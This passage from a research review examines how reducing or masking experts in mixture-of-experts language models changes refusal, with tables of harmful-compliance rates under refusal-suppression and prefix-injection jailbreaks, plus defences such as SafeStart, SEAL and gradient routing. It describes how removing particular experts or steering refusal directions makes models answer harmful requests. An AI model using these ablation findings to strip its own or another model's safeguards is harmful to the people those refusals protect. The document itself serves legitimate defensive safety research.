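The researchers tested seven models and later added two more. They ran each model on the same 472 harmful requests with and without truncation, always selecting the most probable next token so that they could compare the two answers to each request. On Qwen1.5-MoE, under the refusal-suppression jailbreak, 101 answers changed from safe to harmful and 14 changed from harmful to safe, a net increase of 87 harmful answers out of 472, or 18.4 percentage points. Their statistical test gives the probability of a split this lopsided if changes in either direction were equally likely.

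The table gives the harmful compliance rate of the original model, with the change under truncation in brackets. An asterisk marks changes that remain significant after correcting for the 21 tests the researchers planned on the first seven models.

| Model | Experts kept | Plain requests | Refusal suppression | Prefix injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 of 4 | 7.6 (0.0) | 46.6 (+18.4*) | 79.9 (+6.8*) |
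| OLMoE | 6 of 8 | 3.4 (−0.6) | 24.2 (+9.5*) | 30.9 (+5.3) |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4 of 6 | 12.3 (+3.4*) | 43.6 (+6.6*) | 45.3 (−2.3) |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 4 of 6 | 8.7 (+0.8) | 41.7 (+0.8) | 58.5 (+6.8*) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 4 | 1.7 (−0.6) | 6.6 (−0.6) | 0.2 (0.0) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6 of 8 | 1.3 (0.0) | 10.0 (−4.2*) | 5.5 (−3.6*) |
| Moonlight-16B | 4 of 6 | 37.3 (−4.9*) | 86.9 (−5.3*) | 91.7 (−0.6) |
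| DeepSeek-MoE-16B (added later) | 4 of 6 | 18.9 (0.0) | 37.5 (−0.6) | 94.5 (−0.4) |
| Qwen2-57B (added later) | 6 of 8 | 3.6 (+0.4) | 45.3 (+2.3) | 60.6 (+3.0) |

Harmful compliance rose significantly in six of the 21 planned comparisons and fell significantly in four. The falls are too consistent to dismiss, since truncation lowered harmful compliance under refusal suppression in all five runs of the original Qwen3-30B-A3B, by 3.8 to 4.7 points. Moonlight also became safer, although it still answered more than four fifths of the requests in that jailbreak.

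In Qwen3-30B-A3B, truncation to six experts removes 96 of the 384 expert runs that each token normally gets, and refusal stayed about the same or improved. Masking 12 selected experts removes at most 12 of those runs, yet refusals fell by 22 points. The two teams used different releases of the model and different measures, so the comparison is rough, but it again suggests that which experts are missing matters more than how many.

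Heavier truncation raised harmful compliance further in the models that were already affected. Under refusal suppression, OLMoE's harmful compliance rose by 9.5 points with six experts, 22.0 with five and 36.0 with four. DeepSeek-MoE-16B had shown no increase with four of its six experts, but its harmful compliance rose by 13.8 points with three.

Truncation's effect on safety also depends on the jailbreak and varies between models, so no single number describes it and each model needs its own test. When the prompt asked the model to play an "evil confidant", truncation raised harmful compliance by 13.1 points on DeepSeek-V2-Lite but lowered it by 4.5 points on Qwen1.5-MoE. An operator who tested Qwen1.5-MoE only on plain requests would have seen no net change, although 28 answers changed label, compared with 9 when the original model was rerun.

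#### Checking the judges

The figures above come from Llama Guard 3. The HarmBench classifier gives similar increases under refusal suppression (16.5 points on Qwen1.5-MoE, 8.3 on OLMoE and 5.3 on DeepSeek-V2-Lite). The human labels are less uniform. The first annotator's labels imply a rise of 13.6 points on Qwen1.5-MoE (95% interval 9.5 to 19.1) when only clearly harmful answers are counted. The rest of Llama Guard 3's 18.4-point increase comes from partial answers, which became more common under truncation.

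The human labels show harmful answers from DeepSeek-V2-Lite rising by only 2.5 points, which is not statistically significant, or by 4.7 points if partial answers count as harmful. The annotators did not review OLMoE's answers. The evidence for a large increase in fully harmful answers is therefore strong for one model and tentative for the other two.

#### What the usual tests miss

Accuracy tests gave little indication that refusal had weakened. The next table shows scores before and after the same truncation for the eight models with accuracy results. The last column shows the share of harmless XSTest prompts that each model refused.

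| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 58.2 → 57.6 | 58.7 → 56.3 | 24.0 → 18.8 |
| OLMoE | 51.9 → 51.3 | 70.8 → 68.2 | 8.8 → 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 52.8 → 50.9 | 68.5 → 67.0 | 9.6 → 10.8 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 69.9 → 68.3 | 91.1 → 88.5 | 2.0 → 1.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 79.7 → 77.9 | 92.7 → 92.0 | 7.2 → 8.0 |
| Moonlight-16B | 66.9 → 66.1 | 85.9 → 83.2 | 8.4 → 7.6 |
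| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 45.2 → 43.9 | 54.1 → 50.6 | 12.0 → 14.4 |
| Qwen2-57B | 73.1 → 72.9 | 85.8 → 86.5 | 13.2 → 15.2 |

Neither MMLU scores nor over-refusal rates reliably show that refusal has weakened. DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B each lost 1.8 points on MMLU, but under refusal suppression one became more compliant with harmful requests and the other less. Refusals of harmful requests weakened in Qwen1.5-MoE, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Over-refusal fell in Qwen1.5-MoE, as one might expect, but rose slightly in the other two.

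A general loss of quality does not explain the increase either. The researchers tested an official quantized version of Qwen1.5-MoE, which stores each weight in four bits. It lost more accuracy than the truncated model, scoring 56.7 on MMLU and 55.7 on GSM8K, yet its harmful compliance under refusal suppression fell by 8.5 points.

### Permanent compression

Engineers also shrink MoE models permanently, by deleting experts (pruning) or combining several into one (merging). This is closer to a lasting safety ablation than truncation is, because the same experts are missing for every token. In *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression* (ICML workshop, 2026), Szentmiklossy and colleagues compared these methods with quantization and with removing individual weights. They tested Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and varied the proportion of safety data, presumably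 in the sample text used to choose which experts to delete or merge.

Methods that compress experts were highly sensitive to that proportion. HC-SMoE, which merges experts, caused the most instability overall. Quantization was generally more stable but still changed behaviour. Some heavier pruning settings looked more stable on selected fairness tests, even though the models' answers to matched prompts had drifted further from the original model's. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so these findings are a reason to be cautious about compression, but they can't be used to estimate how much damage it does.

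Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also tried static pruning, masking the lowest-scoring quarter of experts in every layer, but this reduced ability so severely that they left the method out of their comparison. The harm to safety from permanently deleting experts is still poorly measured, even though deletion is the most literal form of expert ablation.

### Missing experts or missing weight

In a model that does not renormalize routing weights, truncation both removes experts and lowers the total routing weight. A safety developer needs to know which of these effects weakens refusal, because masking avoids most of the drop in total weight.

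The researchers separated the two by applying the controls described earlier to every token in every layer. The table shows how many points harmful compliance changed under refusal suppression.

| Change to the layer | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation: fewer experts, less weight | +18.4 | +6.6 | +9.5 |
| Fewer experts, total weight restored | +12.3 | −2.1 | +0.6 |
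| All experts, total weight reduced | +4.0 | +8.1 | +4.2 |
| Last selected expert swapped for the next-ranked one | +11.9 | +6.1 | +5.3 |

On Qwen1.5-MoE, refusal weakens mostly because the experts are missing. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, it weakens entirely because of the lost weight, since removing experts with the weight restored had no significant effect. On OLMoE, neither change alone explains the full effect, and about half of it appears only when the two occur together.

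The pattern across models fits this account. All five models that do not renormalize became significantly more compliant under refusal suppression at some level of truncation. Of the four that renormalize, only Qwen3-30B-A3B became significantly more compliant, and only with two experts out of eight, when its accuracy collapsed. Renormalization does not fully protect models, since Ling-lite renormalizes and still became more compliant under prefix injection.

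The last row is the most relevant to a safety ablation. Like masking, the swap brings in the next-ranked expert, and it raised harmful compliance on all three models even though it replaced only the lowest-ranked of the selected experts. The swap is a broader change than masking a few experts because it affects every token, and the researchers tested it only on models where truncation had already weakened refusal. Even so, a developer cannot assume that a substitute expert will preserve refusals just because the router ranked it almost as highly.

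### Why the first tokens matter

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. An answer that opens with "I'm sorry" usually continues as a refusal, while one that opens with "Sure" or the heading of a list usually goes on to help. A small change to the opening can therefore determine whether the model refuses.

In the Qwen1.5-MoE experiment, 92 of the 101 answers that truncation turned from safe to harmful differed from the original at the first token. When truncation left the label unchanged, the original and truncated answers typically diverged at about the tenth token. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 41 of the 63 newly harmful answers differed at the first token and 57 within the first eight.

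Timing alone does not prove cause, so Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used fewer experts only while the server processed the prompt and produced the first token of the answer, then let the original model generate the rest. Harmful compliance on Qwen1.5-MoE still rose by 16.7 points, or 91% of the full effect. The share was 62% on OLMoE and about half on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, though the rise on DeepSeek-V2-Lite was not statistically significant.

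The reverse experiment gave a clearer result. When all experts ran for the prompt and the first token, and fewer ran after that, the increase was at most 0.9 points on each of the three models, so the damage arises before the model has generated most of its answer.

The prompt and the opening of the answer contribute differently in different models. On OLMoE, restoring all experts for every prompt token except the last eliminated the increase, even though the last prompt token and the entire answer still ran with fewer experts. On Qwen1.5-MoE, the same change left an increase of 9.1 points, so the last prompt token, from which the model computes the first word of its answer, matters much more in that model.

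Two other methods of reducing the number of experts used support this explanation. Threshold skipping drops experts whose weights are too small relative to the largest weight. Top-p routing adds experts from the highest weight down until their combined weight reaches a set level. The researchers tuned both to use about as many experts as truncation while generating text, but the methods differ in how many they keep at the last prompt token. Each cell below gives the number of experts kept at that token, followed by the change in harmful compliance.

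| Model | Threshold skipping | Truncation | Top-p routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3.4 experts, −1.9 | 3 experts, +18.4 | 2.4 experts, +30.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4.1 experts, +1.3 | 4 experts, +6.6 | 3.2 experts, +11.2 |
| OLMoE | 7.2 experts, +1.9 | 6 experts, +9.5 | 6.1 experts, +8.9 |

In all three models, the method that kept the most experts at that one position did the least harm. None of the changes under threshold skipping was statistically significant. Top-p routing also lowered GSM8K scores by 4 to 8 points, so some of its effect could reflect wider damage to the model, but threshold skipping shows that a model can run fewer experts for most of an answer without becoming noticeably less safe.

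Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal depends on a single direction in the vectors a model computes, and that removing this direction stops the model from refusing. Truncation shifted the vector at the last prompt token along that direction, toward the side associated with harmless requests. Moving it back removed 97% of the first-token increase on Qwen1.5-MoE and 71% on OLMoE, while shifts in random directions did not. Applying the same shift to the original models, with all experts running, reproduced 100% and 75% of the increase, respectively. With fewer experts, these models apparently represent a harmful request as less harmful and start to answer it.

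### Running all experts at the start

SafeStart, a remedy based on this finding, runs all of the usual k experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, then switches to the reduced number. On Qwen1.5-MoE, 95.6% of generated tokens still used fewer experts. The method kept at least 85% of the speed gain from truncation when the server handled 8 or 32 requests at once.

The table shows the change in harmful compliance, in points, under refusal suppression. The second pair of rows comes from 889 requests that the researchers had not used to design the method, and they fixed the analysis before generating any answers.

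| Test | Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 472 original requests, about two thirds of experts | Truncation | +18.4 | +6.6 | +9.5 |
| | SafeStart | −0.6 | +0.6 | +1.3 |
| 889 new requests, about two thirds of experts | Truncation | +21.4 | +5.8 | +10.3 |
| | SafeStart | +0.6 | +2.6 | +0.8 |
| 472 original requests, half of experts | Truncation | +22.2 | +13.4 | +36.0 |
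| | SafeStart | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.4 |

On the new requests, the researchers had required the upper end of a 90% interval to stay below a margin of 3 points. Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE passed. DeepSeek-V2-Lite failed, with an upper end of 4.4 points, though SafeStart still removed more than half of the increase. Over-refusal with SafeStart was within half a point of the original on all three models, so the method did not restore safety by making them refuse everything. SafeStart also recovered some of the lost accuracy. On Qwen1.5-MoE, GSM8K accuracy was 58.7% originally, 56.3% under truncation and 57.9% with SafeStart.

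The same protection helped with two more elaborate ways of reducing experts. LExI, which gives each layer its own fixed number of experts, raised OLMoE's harmful compliance from 15.6% to 46.4% on a separate set of 448 requests. Protecting the start lowered it to 18.5%. ACE, which skips experts separately for each token, raised Qwen1.5-MoE's rate from 36.4% to 57.4% when it skipped about half of the expert runs. With the start protected, the rate was 35.9%.

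An operator who masks experts for speed can leave the start of each answer alone, because most of the savings come later. A developer who wants to change whether the model refuses has to influence the start, because that is where refusal is determined. *MASCing* applies its masks only while the model processes the conversation, and its large gains suggest that this is an effective stage at which to intervene. A badly chosen mask could also do the most damage at this stage. A mask that began after the first few tokens might still make a harmful answer less useful, but none of the experiments described so far tested one.

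SafeStart protects only the opening of the model's own response, and some jailbreaks move the decision about whether to refuse elsewhere. Under prefix injection, which dictates the opening words, the rise on Ling-lite was 12.5 points with SafeStart and 6.8 points with truncation alone. On Qwen1.5-MoE, a prompt that hid the harmful request among unrelated tasks produced a rise of 5.1 points with SafeStart and almost no change with truncation. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the method. On DeepSeek-MoE-16B, the first token did not account for the effect, although SafeStart with eight protected tokens still removed the increase under refusal suppression.

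## The case that safety is spread across experts and must be trained in

Qwen3-30B-A3B still refused more than 70% of harmful requests after 12 refusal-linked experts were masked. Some researchers conclude that neither harmful nor safe behaviour belongs to a fixed set of experts. If they are right, any list of experts to switch off will be incomplete, and a developer who wants a safer model has to train it to refuse. The training methods proposed so far change only a small part of the model.

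### Routing in Mixtral

Siddiky (2026) examined Mixtral's 256 experts, eight in each layer, in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*. The study is a computer security course project at the University of Hawaiʻi, and its routing analysis uses only 10 harmless and 10 harmful prompts.

Siddiky scored each expert in two ways. The activation score is the expert's share of the selections in its layer, so the eight scores in a layer average 0.125. The gradient score measures how much a small change to the expert's row in the router would affect the model's loss on the prompt. An expert that the router picks often can still have a low gradient score if the choice has little effect on the model's predictions.

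Siddiky then compared each expert's average score on the two groups of prompts. An expert counted as favouring one group if its average activation score was at least 0.08 in that group and at least 0.05 higher than in the other. Experts with a smaller gap counted as shared. The gradient score had much lower cutoffs because its values are much smaller.

| Score | Shared experts | Favour harmless prompts | Favour harmful prompts |
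|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 216 | 22 | 18 |
| Gradient | 245 | 6 | 5 |

Most of Mixtral's experts evidently do similar work on both kinds of prompt, but the exact counts depend on the cutoffs, which Siddiky chose by inspecting the scores. An expert whose share rose from 0.10 on harmless prompts to 0.14 on harmful ones would count as shared, even though it ran 40% more often on the harmful ones. With 10 prompts per group, some of the 40 experts above the activation cutoff may be there only because of the topics the prompts covered.

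Siddiky also counted how many experts account for 80% of all selections, and found 176 for harmless prompts and 174 for harmful ones, compared with 205 if the router spread its choices perfectly evenly. This is weak evidence of similar routing, since the two groups of prompts could use quite different experts and still produce the same count. The lists of highest-scoring experts are more informative. The two groups shared only three of their top ten experts by activation score, but eight by gradient score, and all eight were in the last four layers.

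#### Suppressing five experts

Siddiky tested whether any of these experts affect behaviour by suppressing the five most skewed towards harmless prompts and comparing the model's answers to 100 harmful prompts before and after. Siddiky repeated the test separately with the top five by gradient score. An answer counted as restricted if the model refused or gave no meaningful help with the request.

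| How the five experts were chosen | Restricted before | Restricted after | Changed to harmful | Changed to restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation score | 24 | 14 | 18 | 8 |
| Gradient score | 34 | 22 | 15 | 3 |

The experiment's definition of "restricted" would include garbled text, so the fall cannot come from the model losing the ability to write a refusal. The result is surprising because these five experts run less on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. If only experts that run more on harmful prompts supported refusal, suppressing these five should have made little difference.

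But the numbers are small. If answers were equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 15 to 3 less than 1% of the time. A bigger problem is that the unmodified model gave 24 restricted answers in one run and 34 in the other, a difference of 10, which is about as large as the effect of either intervention.

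The study has no control with five random experts, which would have helped show whether refusal is spread widely or depends on these particular experts. In the same model, *SAFEx* lowered refusals by about 20 points by masking only two experts, chosen using many more prompts. That result fits better with refusal being somewhat concentrated. Siddiky also did not test general ability or suppress the experts that are more active on harmful prompts, which a safety developer would presumably try first.

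### Refusal that bypasses the experts

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) provide better evidence for the distributed view in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*. They first subtracted the refusal direction described by Arditi and colleagues from a layer's output vector. That vector combines the experts' output with contributions from attention and all earlier layers, so they asked how much of the effect they could reproduce using only the experts.

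To get a refusal direction for each expert, they forced the router to send every token to that expert, recorded its outputs on harmful and harmless prompts, and took the difference between the two averages. They then subtracted either one expert's direction or those of all the selected experts in a layer. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral and OLMoE on 100 harmful requests each, with and without safety instructions in the system prompt, the text an operator places before every conversation.

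Subtracting the full direction made the models answer 66% to 94% of the requests. The table shows how much of that success the experts' own directions reproduced on average.

| Directions subtracted | Best location in any layer | Same location as the full method |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 78% | 54% |
| All selected experts in a layer | 78% | 61% |

A single expert reproduced 78% of the effect, but the best expert was different under each of the three system prompts in both GPT-OSS-20B and Mixtral. Many experts seem to carry enough of the refusal signal to be useful for steering, so the 78% figure is weaker evidence that refusal is localized than it might seem. A developer who switched off the best expert for one system prompt might find that another mattered more under the next.

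Safety instructions also appeared to make refusal depend less on the experts. In Mixtral, at the location the full method used, one expert's direction reproduced 49% of the effect with no system prompt and 1% with a long safety prompt. For all selected experts together, the figure fell from 68% to 10%. Marbut and colleagues suggest that the experts handle refusals learned in training, while attention handles those the system prompt asks for. They did not test attention separately, so this remains a hypothesis. Expert ablation cannot remove any refusals that do depend on attention.

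The lower percentages overstate how much refusal remained in some cases. Steering GPT-OSS-20B with one expert's direction at the fixed location cut refusals to 3% of answers, but another 59% neither refused nor answered the request, often because the text was incoherent or the model's private reasoning leaked into the reply. In Mixtral, 48% of answers were still refusals, which is clearer evidence of a signal outside the experts.

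Information about harmfulness is also spread through the network. In *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the vectors inside four other MoE models, and these told harmful prompts from harmless ones with over 96% accuracy at every layer. That accuracy may partly reflect differences in topic and wording between the two kinds of prompt. The information may still be stronger in some experts, since *SAFEx* found that the outputs of certain experts separated harmful and harmless prompts better than those of randomly chosen neighbours. In *RASET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that routing mostly follows a request's topic, and that a model's safety behaviour can change with little change in which experts run.

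### Large experts and small ones

An advocate of expert ablation can reply that Mixtral is a poor test because it has only eight experts per layer. Each one has to serve many purposes, which would explain why harmful and harmless prompts share most of them. A model with many small experts, such as OLMoE, has more room for specialisation. An expert in Mixtral has about 28 times as many parameters as one in OLMoE.

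Marbut and colleagues provide some support for this reply. They compared how often each expert ran on harmful and harmless prompts, using the last five tokens of each prompt, and calculated the entropy of the differences. Higher entropy means that the difference is spread across more experts. They did this for the top-ranked expert in each layer, then for all k selected experts. The table shows their results averaged over the three system prompts.

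| Model | Experts per layer | Parameters per expert | Entropy, top expert only | Entropy, all k experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 8 | 176 million | 3.23 | 3.19 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32 | 24.9 million | 1.48 | 2.04 |
| OLMoE | 64 | 6.3 million | 2.05 | 2.95 |

Mixtral has the highest entropy even though it has the fewest experts, so its differences are more spread out. But the gap narrows when all k experts are counted, and nearly disappears for OLMoE. In GPT-OSS-20B, the highest-ranked expert has only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, so looking at the top expert alone ignores most of what the layer computes. Expert size cannot be the whole explanation either, because OLMoE has smaller experts than GPT-OSS-20B but higher entropy.

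Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, looked for specialisation in ten models with between 3.8 billion and 120 billion parameters. Mixtral was not among them, but OLMoE, both GPT-OSS models and several Qwen3 models were. They first identified the words in maths questions that most affected the model's loss. They then gave a high score to experts that run often on maths and mainly process those words:

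$$g(e) = P(e \mid \text{maths}) \times \left[P(\text{specific} \mid e) - P(\text{common} \mid e)\right]$$

An expert that runs on 20% of maths tokens, 70% of which are specific to the subject, scores 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.08. An expert that runs twice as often but handles equal numbers of specific and common tokens scores zero. When the researchers tripled the router weight of the highest-scoring expert, accuracy on a sample of maths questions rose in all ten models, by 3% to 45%. They conclude that each model has at least one expert specialised in maths.

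That conclusion may be too strong. In a follow-up, Do and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B on biology questions. It scored 76.4% unmodified and 78.7% when they multiplied the weights of its 20 "biology" experts by five. But it also scored 77.0% when they cut those weights to a tenth, which should have lowered its score if the model relied on these experts for biology. Promoting five or ten experts instead of 20 lowered accuracy to about 73%. Changing the router can improve performance in a subject, but the gain does not show that the chosen experts hold the knowledge.

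A model has to refuse requests about malware, fraud and poisons, and even if subject specialists exist, these requests may pass through different experts. Marbut and colleagues tested whether experts flagged by their routing are more useful for changing refusal than experts drawn at random from the rest. With no system prompt, directions from flagged experts in GPT-OSS-20B produced harmful answers 32% of the time on average, compared with 12% for random experts. The figures were 25% and 23% in Mixtral. In OLMoE, which has the smallest experts of the three, they were 27% and 28%, so the routing differences did not help.

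The selection method may be partly responsible. *SAFEx* distinguishes experts that detect harmful content from experts that control the response, and Marbut and colleagues acknowledge that comparing harmful with harmless prompts may mainly find the detectors. SteerMoE instead compares refusals with harmful answers, which should better identify experts that affect the response. Its gains were modest, though, and the shuffled masks in *MASCing* remain the best evidence that particular experts matter.

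The architecture reply is therefore only partly right. Siddiky's results should not be generalised to models with many small experts, but small experts do not guarantee that refusal is localised. An uneven spread best fits all these experiments. Some experts matter more than others, the important ones vary with the prompt, and part of the mechanism lies outside the experts. Disabling a few experts can then have a large effect without giving a developer reliable control over refusal.

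### Training the experts that always run

Training avoids the problem of finding the right experts, because a developer can choose where to put new safety behaviour. In SEAL, Meng and colleagues put it in the shared experts, which a jailbreak cannot bypass by changing the routing.

#### The procedure

The method freezes the original model and attaches a small trainable update to each of the three weight matrices in every shared expert. This technique, called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), writes the update as the product of two thin matrices:

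$$W' = W + BA$$

In Qwen1.5-MoE, each of these weight matrices has 5,632 × 2,048 entries, or about 11.5 million. At rank 64, A and B together have 64 × (5,632 + 2,048) entries, or about 0.49 million. Three matrices in each of 24 layers give 35.4 million trainable parameters, which is 0.25% of the model.

The training data is a public collection of 41,251 prompts, each with a safer and a less safe answer labelled by people. The team used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another without a separate reward model. For a prompt x with safe answer s and unsafe answer u, the loss is

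$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(s \mid x)}{\pi_0(s \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(u \mid x)}{\pi_0(u \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, π₀ is the original model's probability, σ is the logistic function and β is 0.1. The two models are identical at the start, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the safe answer and halves that of the unsafe one, the bracket becomes 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.63. After training, the developer can add BA to the original weights, so the finished model runs as fast as the original.

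A variant, SEAL++, adds a penalty for changing neurons whose activity already differs strongly between harmful and harmless prompts. The penalty is meant to let training add new safety behaviour without overwriting what the model already has. The two versions usually produce similar results.

#### Safety and ability

Meng and colleagues tested four models, using GPT-5-nano to label each answer as refusal, compliance or unclear. The table shows the results for the basic version of SEAL. The middle columns give harmful compliance rates, and the ability column averages five tests of maths, general knowledge, science questions and truthfulness.

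| Model | Parameters trained | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | After harmful fine-tuning | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.25% | 27.5 → 15.6 | 66.4 → 57.5 | 86.9 → 74.3 | 49.9 → 49.5 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 0.22% | 61.3 → 8.5 | 70.1 → 46.8 | 94.1 → 86.5 | 43.9 → 43.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.11% | 20.7 → 2.4 | 53.6 → 33.8 | 77.8 → 48.9 | 61.5 → 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.06% | 5.8 → 1.1 | 31.9 → 24.0 | 53.2 → 47.1 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

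Every model became safer on every safety measure, and average ability fell by no more than 0.7 points (1.4 with SEAL++). That is a smaller loss than the 2 to 5 points in the defensive tests of *MASCing*, though the two studies used different ability tests. However, three of the four defended models still complied with at least a third of the jailbreak prompts, and Qwen1.5-MoE complied with more than half.

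The starting rates here, 61.3% for DeepSeek-MoE-16B and 27.5% for Qwen1.5-MoE, are surprisingly high. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measured harmful compliance of 18.9% and 7.6% for the same models on plain requests. The two studies used different prompts and judges. A judge that sorts answers into refusal and compliance may count a vague or harmless reply as compliance. If so, some of the improvement comes from the models refusing more explicitly rather than giving harmful help less often.

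For the same reason, over-refusal needs testing, but the main results do not include a test for it. Training on tens of thousands of safety examples could easily make a model more likely to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. The five ability tests would hardly detect this, because few of their questions resemble harmful requests.

#### Shared or routed experts

Meng and colleagues tested on Qwen1.5-MoE whether it matters which experts are trained. They applied the SEAL++ settings to the routed experts with the highest safety scores. They trained either three per layer, which roughly matches the number of parameters trained in the shared experts, or ten, which raises the number of parameters to four to five times as many.

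| Experts trained | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 66.4 |
| 3 routed per layer | 22.2 | 66.0 |
| 10 routed per layer | 18.8 | 63.7 |
| Shared only | 13.1 | 56.5 |
| Shared and 3 routed per layer | 8.2 | 61.8 |

Training the shared experts worked better than training ten routed experts in each layer, probably because a routed expert learns only from the tokens it receives. The researchers found that routed experts got a weaker training signal. A different training objective gave a similar result, with harmful compliance of 11.7% for shared experts and 24.6% for routed ones.

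Training both kinds of expert together gave the lowest rate on plain requests but did worse on jailbreaks than training the shared experts alone. The extra training apparently helped most when a request already looked harmful. The comparison covers only one model, whose shared expert is unusually wide, so the advantage may be smaller in other models.

A further experiment bears on whether safety moves into the shared experts. The team zeroed the neurons in the routed experts that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Compliance with plain harmful requests rose to 74.2% in the original DeepSeek-MoE-16B but was only 13.8% in the SEAL version. The trained shared experts could evidently support refusal even with part of the routed experts disabled.

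In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B the result was the opposite. The same attack left the original model at 5.9% but raised the SEAL version from 1.1% to 13.2%. On jailbreak prompts, the rates under attack were 38.2% for the original and 49.1% for the SEAL version. GLM-4.7-Flash was also slightly worse with SEAL than without. Qwen3.5's shared expert has an inner width of only 512, about a tenth of Qwen1.5's. Meng and colleagues suggest that it is too small to make up for damage to the routed experts, and that training it may have disturbed the routing on which the model's existing safety depended. A developer can therefore make a model safer in normal use but more vulnerable to attack.

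#### How much retraining SEAL avoids

SEAL leaves at least 99.75% of the parameters unchanged, and the update takes up only 75 to 135 megabytes. But it still requires training, with three passes through the 41,251 preference pairs. Each step runs the whole network forward and passes the error back through it, so training 0.25% of the parameters takes far more computation than 0.25% of full training. SEAL used two or four H100 GPUs, depending on the model, whereas the surrogate in *MASCing* needed only minutes on one.

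SEAL is much cheaper than repeating a model's safety training from scratch, and a small laboratory could run it. But it needs a suitable set of labelled answers and a model with shared experts. Mixtral, Qwen3-30B-A3B, OLMoE and the GPT-OSS models have no shared experts, so SEAL cannot help with several of the models in which researchers have studied refusal most closely.

### Adding and subtracting weight updates

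For models without shared experts, *SAFEx* offers an alternative that edits selected routed experts. A developer first trains LoRA updates for those experts, one that makes responses safer and another that makes them more toxic. The safe update can then be added to the original weights, or the toxic one subtracted:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \Delta W_{\text{safe}} \quad \text{or} \quad W_{\text{new}} = W - \Delta W_{\text{toxic}}$$

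Suppose training on toxic answers moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.53. The update is +0.03, and subtracting it from the original weight gives 0.47. The hope is that if the update makes harmful answers more likely, an equal step in the opposite direction makes them less likely. This is a reasonable approximation for small steps but can fail for large ones. Subtracting the update may also reverse useful things the model learned from the toxic examples, such as how to follow detailed instructions.

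The team's conference slides report that changing a small subset of experts significantly improved refusal under adversarial prompts. They don't give figures for the improvement, the share of parameters trained or how much ability the model retained, so the claim is much weaker evidence than SEAL's results. The number of parameters involved could certainly be small, since the 12 experts that *SAFEx* masked in Qwen3-30B-A3B hold about 0.2% of the model's weights, and low-rank updates to them would train even fewer parameters.

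Merging avoids full retraining about as much as SEAL does. Someone has to train the updates first, but a developer can then combine them, change their strength or remove them without further training. Unlike masking, merging also keeps the expert's other functions largely intact.

Choosing which experts to train is harder. The control experts in *SAFEx* run less during jailbreaks, so a safe update placed in them would have the least effect where it is most needed. The detection experts, which are active on both plain requests and jailbreaks, would be a more promising target. Training routed experts may still do little against jailbreaks. When Meng and colleagues trained three per layer in Qwen1.5-MoE, harmful compliance fell by 5.3 points on plain requests but only 0.4 points on jailbreaks.

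## The case for training modules that can be removed later

Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place. A model trained with SEAL may decline a question about making a virus more dangerous, but any knowledge it has of viruses remains in its weights, where a jailbreak or fine-tuning may bring it out. Pruning harm-related weights has the same problem. Other researchers want to delete the knowledge itself. Their strongest argument is that deletion works cleanly only if the developer decides during training where to store the knowledge.

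Nothing in ordinary training confines what a model learns about a subject to one part of the network. Each text adjusts all the active weights that could have helped predict it, so what a model learns about viruses ends up in many experts, in the attention layers, and in weights also used for harmless biology. A developer who later deletes a few experts will leave much of the hazardous knowledge in place, lose useful knowledge, or both. A developer who instead confines the hazardous material to a removable module during training, and trains the rest of the network to work without it, can later remove that material by deleting the module.

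Deleting a model's knowledge requires different tests from changing its disposition to refuse. A model without the knowledge may still try to answer a harmful request and get it wrong, so its refusal rate is weak evidence of whether the knowledge is gone. Researchers measure the model's loss on text from the removed subject, or its accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Suppressed knowledge can look like deleted knowledge on both measures. Relearning tests, which train the model on the removed subject and record how quickly its performance recovers, help distinguish the two.

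### Gradient routing

The basic technique comes from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*. A training step has a forward pass, in which the network makes a prediction, and a backward pass, which calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. These rates of change are the gradients, and the optimizer uses them to adjust the weights. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass alone but multiplies gradients by a mask that depends on the training example:

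$$\frac{\tilde{\partial} L(z)}{\tilde{\partial} v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{(v,u)}(z)\,\frac{\tilde{\partial} L(z)}{\tilde{\partial} u}\,\frac{\partial u(z)}{\partial v}$$

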